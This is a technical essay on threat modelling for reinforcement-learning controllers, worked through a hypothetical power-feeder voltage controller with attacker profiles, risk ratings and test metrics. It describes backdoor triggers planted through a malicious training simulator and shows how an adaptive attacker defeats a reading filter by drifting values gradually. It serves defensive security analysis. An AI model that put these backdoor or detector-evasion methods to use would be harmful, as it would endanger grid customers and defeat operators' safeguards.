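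The false ultrasonic echoes in Clark and colleagues' experiment are among the more plausible attacks, because the sound reached the robot's distance sensor from outside. Encrypting the connection between the sensor and the computer would have made no difference, because the sensor correctly measured an echo it had received. A camera or a count of wheel turns could have shown that the distance reading was wrong.

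### Interference that has already happened

Attackers regularly obtain some of the access that these studies assume. In March 2025, the United Nations agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications jointly expressed grave concern about growing interference with satellite navigation. This interference includes *jamming*, which drowns out the signal, and *spoofing*, which replaces it with a false one. Aircraft and ships have lost their position or received a wrong one. An attacker could remove one of the delivery vehicle's observations by jamming, or falsify it by spoofing, without any contact with the vehicle.

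Intruders have also reached industrial controls. In April 2025, someone took over the controls of a dam at Bremanger in Norway and left a valve open for about four hours. Norway's police security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security described intrusions that had changed pressure values at a water utility, set off false alarms from a fuel tank gauge, and changed the temperature and humidity in a grain silo. The Polish response team CERT Polska reported in January 2026 that attackers had cut communications with more than 30 wind and solar farms in December 2025, although the farms kept generating electricity.

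In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, intruders opened breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. The outage did not result from one failure setting off the next. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues overstate what happened when they cite the 2015 and 2016 attacks as a case of cascading failures that affected millions of people.

These incidents show only that outsiders can falsify positions, change measurements and operate equipment. None of the official accounts mentions a learned controller.

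There appears to be no documented attack on a deep reinforcement learning controller in service. The attacks that Demontis and colleagues catalogue are all research experiments, and the studies of power grids and traffic signals report no real attacks either. This absence is only weak evidence of safety, because few such controllers are in service, their owners have little reason to publicise a breach, and an investigator who finds a falsified meter reading may never ask what kind of program acted on it.

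### Does a simulated attack count?

Most of the numbers in this field come from simulators, where the attacker has perfect access and the victim has no other layers of protection, so they may overstate the risk to real systems. The printed patch and the SleeperNets backdoor both did much worse on physical robots than such attacks do in simulation. But DGBA, a backdoor designed for real cameras, usually worked on a physical robot, so part of the gap comes from testing attacks that nobody had adapted to hardware.

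All of these tests used small robots in controlled spaces. They show that learned controllers can be fooled outside a simulator, but they don't provide failure rates for substations or cars moving at speed.

Simulators are also more accurate in some fields than in others. A simulated camera image leaves out glare, dirt and motion blur, so it is doubtful both that an attacker would have the assumed access and that the attack would have the simulated effect. The equations for power flow are well established, so if a controller receives the false voltages and sends the resulting commands, the simulated effect on the grid is probably about right. Pan and colleagues expect their results to hold for real grids because their larger test grid, with 36 substations and 59 lines, approaches a realistic size. That is still small for a national network, but the main difference from a real grid is that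 their simulation has no dispatcher and no protection against an attacker who keeps cutting lines.

A more informative experiment would put a learned grid controller behind a real state estimator, with working interlocks and a trained dispatcher, and give the attackers access only to the kinds of meters and controls that intruders have already reached.

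## Building and testing a threat model: a voltage controller worked through

A distribution feeder is the local power line that carries electricity from a substation to homes and businesses. The voltage falls along the line as customers draw power, and rises where solar panels feed power in. The hypothetical controller in this section manages one feeder that supplies 3,000 homes, and must keep the voltage at every point between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. Every 15 minutes the controller reads 40 meters, and a deep Q-network chooses the settings for a battery, two capacitor banks and a *tap changer*, which raises or lowers the voltage of the whole feeder in small steps. All numbers about this feeder, its attackers and its tests are invented unless a source is named.

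The procedure has nine steps:

1. Fix the scope and the assets.
2. Draw the data flows of training and deployment.
3. Cross each component with each security requirement.
4. Write attacker profiles.
5. State each profile as a decision process.
6. Rate feasibility and consequence.
7. Choose tests.
8. List what the model excludes.
9. State what triggers a revision.

### Scope and assets

*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) defines an asset as a valuable object that requires protection. It distinguishes assets that are valuable in themselves from those that protect other assets or lead to them. On the feeder, the voltage at customers' sockets is valuable in itself, while the file of trained weights matters mostly because someone who has it can prepare an attack on the voltage.

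Checklists from information technology can miss this. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) sorts machine-learning assets into five layers: data, software, storage, system and network. With this list, the utility's engineers would remember passwords, containers and network switches they might otherwise forget, but it leaves out the tap changer and the voltage. It is safer to start from the physical harm and work back to the computers.

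*strideSEA* (2025) adds a useful step, turning the threats into security objectives and giving each a weight. The utility might give 5 to keeping voltages within limits, 3 to keeping household meter data private and 1 to keeping the policy secret. It can later use these weights to settle disagreements about which test to fund first.

### Two data flows

In deployment, the meters send readings over a radio network to the control room. The policy chooses settings, and commands go to the equipment, which changes the feeder's voltages. The meters then record the new voltages.

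During training, a simulator from an outside firm combines a model of the feeder with recorded loads. The utility's own code calculates the reward from the simulated voltages. The experience memory stores the steps, and the training program updates the weights. An engineer runs an acceptance test before installing the weights.

Drawing the training and deployment flows on one page shows a connection that a diagram of deployment alone would hide. The utility retrains the controller every three months on loads it calculates from the meter readings, so anyone who falsifies readings in June also corrupts the training data for July, even if unintentionally.

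### Components against requirements

The next step asks how an attacker could violate confidentiality, integrity or availability at each component:

| Component | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meters and radio link | Readings show when homes are empty | False voltages cause wrong settings | Old readings hide a change |
| The feeder itself | Anyone connected can measure the local voltage | Large loads switched together move the true voltages | An open breaker leaves nothing to control |
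| Commands to equipment | Commands help a rival copy the policy | The equipment does something else | The tap changer stays where it was |
| Simulator and load records | The feeder model lets an attacker rehearse | False responses teach a bad policy | Retraining misses its deadline |
| Reward code | It shows which violations cost little | Training favours the wrong settings | Training never converges |
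| Experience memory | It contains household data | The network learns repeatedly from false records | Lost records delay training |
| Weights and updates | An attacker can prepare attacks offline | A different policy runs | The controller can't restart |

Microsoft's STRIDE method uses a similar table with six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *SecMLOps* (2026) applies STRIDE to a machine-learning system by pairing each of the six threats with external entities, processes, data flows and data stores, and gives each cell a probability and an impact. *AegisShield* (2025) mentions STRIDE-AI, Mauri and Damiani's 2022 adaptation of STRIDE to machine learning.

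STRIDE includes at least one threat that the table above lacks, repudiation, which means that someone can deny having done something. It leads the utility to ask whether its logs would prove who replaced a weight file. But STRIDE concentrates on software, and the second row of the table is hard to fit into it. Suppose a company that controls 400 car chargers on the feeder starts them all at once, waits for the tap changer to raise the voltage, and then switches them off. Every message is genuine and nobody has exceeded their permissions, yet the voltage may go above 1.05.

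With three attackers, the table's 21 cells make 63 combinations, too many to study in detail. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compares two ways to cut such a list. With STRIDE, analysts find the threats and then rank them. With an extended version, eSTRIDE, they analyse the assets first and look for threats only where the risk is important, so they should not need to rank them. eSTRIDE saves work, but it could miss threats to a simulator, which looks unimportant until someone realises that an attacker can use it to plant a backdoor. A utility that uses eSTRIDE should therefore keep a list of the cells it skipped.

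*Attack trees* show how steps combine. The root is the attacker's goal, and each branch below it needs either any one of its sub-steps or all of them. Suppose an attacker must control two particular meters to push the voltage too high with false readings, and has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into each. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of both is 4 per cent. If both meters have the same password, it is 20 per cent. The tree shows that shared password, which a table that treats each meter separately would miss. The tree still leaves out any attack its author didn't think of.

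MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, can supply some of the missing branches. It lists tactics and techniques against AI systems, with case studies. The team can use it to check whether they have forgotten a known technique such as poisoning, but its entries don't show how far a voltage reading must shift before this particular policy makes a mistake.

### Three attackers

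*Threat Modeling for AI* describes an attacker's capability as a degree of control or visibility over a specific asset. Applied to the feeder, that gives profiles with separate entries for reading and writing:

| | Remote intruder | Simulator supplier | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Push voltages outside the limits | Make the controller lower the voltage when a trigger appears | Cause violations on one chosen day |
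| Reads | 6 of the 40 meters | Simulated states and actions | Everything |
| Writes | The same 6 readings, in operation | The simulated feeder's responses, in training | The weight file |
| Budget | 0.03 per reading, for at most 4 decisions in a row and 8 a day | 1 per cent of training steps | One replacement |
| Must avoid | An alarm for readings outside 0.95 to 1.05 | Odd results in the acceptance test | A failed acceptance test |

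The supplier's trigger could be a pattern of small voltage dips. Any customer with a large enough machine could produce it by switching the machine on and off, so the attacker would need no access to the utility's network after training.

Each profile then becomes a decision process, which forces its author to fill in what a description leaves vague. For the intruder, the aim needs a number. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues measure how far each voltage lies outside its limits. With this feeder's limits, their measure for point i at time t is

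Ωᵢ,ₜ = max{Vᵢ,ₜ − 1.05, 0.95 − Vᵢ,ₜ, 0}

where V is the true voltage. The intruder looks for a rule ν, based on the six readings seen so far, that achieves

max over ν of E[Σₜ Σᵢ Ωᵢ,ₜ]

subject to |o†ᵢ,ₜ − oᵢ,ₜ| ≤ 0.03 for the six meters, the timing limits in the table, and o† = o for the other 34.

The supplier's decision process runs in the simulator. At each step the supplier sees the simulated state and the controller's action. It may replace the next state in 1 per cent of steps. The insider decides only once, choosing the policy that does the most damage on the chosen day from those that pass the acceptance test.

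The form of the budget matters as well as its size. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues study an attacker who cuts generators' output, where the fractions cut from each generator may add up to at most K. With K = 2, the attacker can shut down two generators or halve the output of four. But halving four requires breaking into two more generators, and breaking in is probably the hard part. A limit on the number of generators would describe that attacker better. For the same reason, the intruder here has a limit on the number of meters.

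Suppose the true voltage is 0.98 at the far end of the feeder and 1.03 beside a solar farm. The learned policy behaves roughly like a rule that raises the tap until no reading is below 0.97, unless that would take a reading above 1.05. Each tap step adds 0.00625, the step size in the simulations by Chung and Zhang. Three steps would leave the solar farm at 1.049, just inside the limit, and four would take it to 1.055. To cause four steps, the intruder must lower the far-end reading by about 0.029. The intruder must also lower the solar farm's reading by at least 0.005, or the policy would stop at three. An intruder whose six meters don't allow both changes can't cause the fourth step.

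### A profile with a belief attached

The profiles above are fixed, but a defender can also treat the attacker as unknown and learn about them. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for firms that run many customers' solar panels and batteries as if they were one power station. These firms usually don't know the layout of the grid. The defence makes small, secret changes to the output of some devices and checks whether the expected voltage response appears at others. A missing or distorted response may mean that someone is tampering with the system.

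The attacker's profile has five parts:

θ = (a, s, k, t₀, type)

Here a is aggressiveness and s is stealth, both between 0 and 1, k sets how steeply the attack builds up, and t₀ is when it starts. The type is false readings, altered commands or blocked data. For false readings, the change to a voltage is

a(1 − s) × V_max × tanh(k(t − t₀))

so it grows smoothly from zero towards a(1 − s) times the largest possible change. An attacker with a = 0.8 and s = 0.5 settles at 40 per cent of the maximum, and so does one with a = 0.4 and s = 0. Stealth in this model therefore only makes the attack smaller. A real intruder might instead send large changes shaped to imitate the expected response.

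The attacker chooses the action with the best balance of impact, risk of detection and cost. The defender holds a probability distribution over attacker profiles and updates it from the detector's outputs after each episode. Algikar and colleagues do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also raises the estimates for similar profiles, but the principle is Bayes' rule. Suppose the defender gives false readings a probability of 50 per cent, altered commands 30 per cent and blocked data 20 per cent. The expected response then fails to appear. This would happen in 30, 60 and 90 per cent of cases respectively. Multiplying each initial probability by the matching figure and rescaling the results gives about 29, 35 and 35 per cent, so false readings are no longer the most likely attack.

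The belief then guides a reinforcement learning program that chooses the secret changes. Algikar and colleagues tested it on simulated grids with 13 and 123 buses, and scored how well it identified the attack type from 0 to 1. On the larger grid, when the attacker's profile shifted over time, the guidance raised the score of a program trained with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, from 0.513 to 0.696. With PPO, the score fell from 0.664 to 0.649. PPO did worse with the guidance in all six comparisons across the two grids, so the paper's conclusion that the method "consistently outperforms standalone RL baselines" fits only the TD3 version. Scores also varied widely between the ten runs of each test, with standard deviations up to 0.26.

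Algikar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who coordinate several devices or try to cancel the secret signal. The profile is still a good model for the feeder, because anyone who disagrees with it can identify the number they would change.

### Rating one attack

ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, offers five factors for judging how feasible an attack is: elapsed time, specialist expertise, knowledge of the system, window of opportunity and equipment. They work just as well for a feeder. The standard includes example point values, but the simpler scale here, from 0 for easy to 4 for very hard, is invented. For the intruder's attack on the far-end and solar farm meters, the ratings are:

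| Factor | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three months to get into the meters and learn the daily pattern | 3 |
| Expertise | Network intrusion and some power engineering | 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Meter locations and typical voltages, but not the weights | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | The meters are always online, but the attack needs a sunny hour with low demand | 1 |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer | 0 |

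The total is 9 out of 20. If 0 to 6 counts as high feasibility, 7 to 13 as medium and 14 or more as low, this attack has medium feasibility.

The standard rates consequences for safety, money, operations and privacy. A voltage of 1.055 for an hour is unlikely to hurt anyone, so safety gets 1 out of 4. Some solar inverters may switch off and some customers may complain, so money and operations get 2 each. The intruder sees six households' data, so privacy gets 1. The overall rating is the highest of the four scores, 2, because an average could understate a serious consequence. Medium feasibility and a consequence rating of 2 make this a medium risk.

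The team should then check how easily the answer changes. If someone starts selling a tool that breaks into this type of meter, elapsed time and expertise might both drop to 1. The total would then fall to 5, and feasibility would become high without any change to the controller.

Adding scores can hide an impossible step. An attack that is trivial in four respects but has no window of opportunity would total 4 and count as highly feasible. An impossible step should rule out the attack, whatever the total. The factors also describe a single attack, so they don't reflect that one malicious simulator could reach every utility that trains with it.

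IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, links the rating to what the utility buys. The utility divides its equipment into zones joined by conduits and sets a target security level for each. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 covers skilled, highly motivated attackers with extensive resources. The intruder here fits level 3, which assumes sophisticated methods, moderate resources and skills specific to industrial control. The target determines, for example, how strongly the meters must authenticate their messages. But a zone can meet level 3 even if the policy inside it reacts badly to a reading that is wrong by 0.03, so the utility must also test the policy.

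### What to measure

The basic measures are the return and the number of constraint violations under attack. The utility should record both, along with the depth of each violation. Voltages of 1.051 and 1.12 each count as one violation, but Ω is 0.001 for the first and 0.07 for the second.

*Attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the attack causes the harm named in the profile. To measure it, testers also need trials without the attack. Suppose they simulate 100 days and find violations on 15 days without the attack and on 40 with it. A reported rate of 40 per cent would include some violations that the attack didn't cause. If both runs use the same loads and random numbers, the testers can consider only the 85 days that had no violations without the attack. If the attack caused a violation on 28 of those days, its success rate is 33 per cent.

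The *smallest successful budget* is the least change that causes the harm:

ε* = min{ε : some attack within ε succeeds}

In the calculation above, ε* is about 0.029. For a real network, testing gives only an upper limit on ε*, because a better attack may succeed with a smaller change. A certificate gives a lower limit. If testers succeed at 0.029 and a certificate covers changes up to 0.004, ε* lies between the two. ε* also varies from hour to hour, so the utility needs its lowest value as well as its average.

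Behzadan and Munir complained in 2018 that researchers chose their measures ad hoc, which made results hard to compare. They drew attention to a less common measure from Ogunmolu, Gans and Summers (2017), in *Minimax Iterative Dynamic Game*, that charges the attacker for effort and sets no fixed budget. The attacker maximises

E[Σₜ c(xₜ, uₜ) − γ g(vₜ)]

where c is the cost to the controller in state x after action u, v is the attacker's disturbance, g is its size and γ is the price of effort. At a very high price the attacker does nothing. As the price falls, the attacks get larger, and at some critical value γ* the damage becomes unacceptable. Robustness is 1/γ*.

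Suppose every 0.01 of false voltage causes 3 violations, and the attacker's penalty for adding v hundredths is γv². The attacker maximises 3v − γv², so it chooses v = 3/(2γ) and causes 9/(2γ) violations. If 9 violations are unacceptable, γ* is 0.5 and robustness, 1/γ*, is 2. For a better controller, with only 1 violation per 0.01 of false voltage, γ* is about 0.056 and robustness is 18.

γ* should be defined as the largest value at which the attacker causes unacceptable damage. Ogunmolu and colleagues define it as the smallest, and Behzadan and Munir repeat this. In the example, every value below 0.5 also leads to unacceptable damage, so there is no smallest one. Ogunmolu and colleagues themselves say that a large γ* means poor robustness, which fits only the corrected definition.

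The measure's main advantage is that testers don't have to guess a budget, since they can plot the damage for a range of prices. Its scale is harder to interpret. The better controller withstands false voltages three times as large (0.09 compared with 0.03) but scores nine times as high. Doubling every cost in c also doubles γ*, so scores are comparable only between controllers tested with the same costs.

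### A published test of a voltage controller

Chung and Zhang's study of adversarial training comes close to the feeder example. Their controller sees bus voltages, battery charge and the previous settings of its equipment, and the reward charges for voltage deviations, switching and power losses. Training lasted 9,000 simulated days. After the first 1,000, the training program attacked about half of the days by altering the voltages in the next observation before storing it in the experience memory. One controller trained against FGSM and another against PGD, which here took 20 steps. The average rewards and switching rates were:

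| Training | No attack | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Switches per hour under FGSM | Switches per hour under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | – | – |
| Against FGSM | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 7.58 | 7.18 |
| Against PGD | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 8.69 | 6.24 |

Adversarial training improved the reward even without an attack, which is unusual. Chung and Zhang suggest that the attacks made the controller explore more.

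The PGD-trained controller had no violations under either attack, but it switched equipment 39 per cent more often under FGSM than under PGD. An attacker who wanted to wear out the tap changer would therefore choose FGSM, and a tester who counted only violations would miss the difference. For the feeder, this is a reason to add equipment wear as a second aim for the intruder and to test for it separately.

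Chung and Zhang used a single budget, 0.1 of nominal voltage on every reading. Their results therefore can't show whether 0.03 on six meters would defeat the ordinary controller, or how much more than 0.1 the hardened ones would withstand. The utility would need to repeat the test at several budgets, altering readings only from the meters the intruder can reach.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

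A defence changes which attack works best, so repeating the old attack is a poor test of the defence. Behzadan and Munir noted that the defences then available for classifiers had all proved weak against attackers who adapted to them. They also describe a detector for game-playing controllers that predicts each observation from earlier ones, then compares the actions the policy would take on the predicted and received observations. It caught 60 to 100 per cent of attacks in five Atari games, but those attacks came from three standard methods that are not designed to evade a detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could alter the observations gradually, so that its predictions drifted too.

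The same thing could happen on the feeder. Suppose the utility adds a filter that rejects any reading that moves by more than 0.01 between decisions, after allowing for the controller's own tap changes. The original attack lowers the far-end reading by 0.029 in one step, so the filter blocks it every time, and the utility could truthfully report a 100 per cent detection rate. An intruder who knows the rule lowers the reading by 0.009 at a time. If the load stays steady, the total reaches 0.027 after three decisions and the limit of 0.03 at the fourth, and the voltage at the solar farm goes above 1.05 within the hour.

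The filter has made the attack slower but no less harmful. The attack still succeeds because the profile allows the intruder four decisions in a row, but it would fail with a limit of three. The team therefore needs a reason for setting the limit at four, such as how long a control room operator takes to notice that something is wrong.

In a fair test, the attacker has the final weights, the filter's rules and time to train against both, but can change only the readings that the profile allows. Testers must repeat the test after every fix. They should also report how much computing the search used, because failing to find an attack in ten minutes is weak evidence that none exists.

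Algikar and colleagues use "adaptive" in a weaker sense. Their attacker's profile changes from one episode to the next, but the attacker doesn't work out how to hide from the detector. Surviving that test shows that the defender can follow a changing opponent, but it is much weaker evidence that the defender can withstand an opponent who has studied the defence.

### Exclusions and revision

A threat model needs a list of what it leaves out, with a reason for each item and the name of whoever deals with it instead. For the feeder, the list might be:

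- Physical damage to lines and transformers. The controller can't prevent it, and the utility's repair plan covers it.
- More than six compromised meters at once. The meters come from several manufacturers and use different passwords, and the network security team checks this.
- Attacks on the inverters' own protection software. The manufacturers are responsible.
- Bad behaviour that results from a poorly designed reward, with no attacker involved. The safety tests cover it.

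The second exclusion is the weakest. If the utility later buys all its meters from one manufacturer, an intruder might compromise 40 as easily as six, and the results for six would no longer apply.

Some changes call only for new tests. For example, retraining the controller every three months can remove an old weakness or create a new one, so each new set of weights needs testing. Other changes call for a new threat model: a different simulator, a new type of meter, much more solar power on the feeder, a published attack on similar equipment, or an intrusion at another utility. The team should also set a date to review the threat model, such as 12 months ahead, because a gradual change may not trigger a review.

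### Two objections

One objection to this procedure is that a list of threats covers only what its writers thought of. The history of the field supports this objection, since Behzadan and Munir's 2018 list of components left out the stored weights and the simulator, and researchers later attacked both.

The objection is weaker against the table of components than against a list of techniques, because the table records what an attacker could make false or unavailable, whatever the method. If somebody discovers a new way to change a meter reading, such as heating the meter, the attack still belongs in the first row. A test of false readings up to 0.03 still applies if the new method stays within the intruder's limits. A missing row is more serious, and no table is guaranteed to be complete. The best protection is a safeguard that works whatever the cause, such as a separate voltage sensor at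 the solar farm that switches control to a conventional regulator when the voltage goes above 1.05.

A second objection is that the profiles are guesses. Nobody knows whether an intruder would reach six meters or 12, and a precise formula can make a guess look like a measurement. Using a belief over profiles makes the uncertainty explicit, but the belief can be wrong too. Algikar and colleagues prove that the defender's average loss from not knowing the attacker is at most

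L_θ √tr(Σ) + L²/λ

where Σ describes how spread out the belief is, λ is how strongly the learning program follows the game-theoretic guidance, and L_θ and L limit how fast the results can change with the attacker's profile and the defender's action. They describe this as a limit on the harm from a mistaken belief. But the average assumes that the attacker really does come from the defender's belief. A defender who is confident and wrong has a small Σ and therefore a reassuring bound, while the actual loss may be large.

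Many decisions need only a rough estimate of how likely each attacker is. Suppose the utility can afford either independent voltage sensors or a second simulator from a different supplier, but not both. The sensors would prevent 8 violations a year if the attacker is the intruder and none if it is the current supplier. The second simulator would prevent 20 if the attacker is the current supplier and none if it is the intruder. The simulator is the better purchase if the current supplier is more than 0.4 times as likely to attack as the intruder. Engineers who disagree about that ratio but all put it between 0.05 and 0.3 would still choose the sensors.
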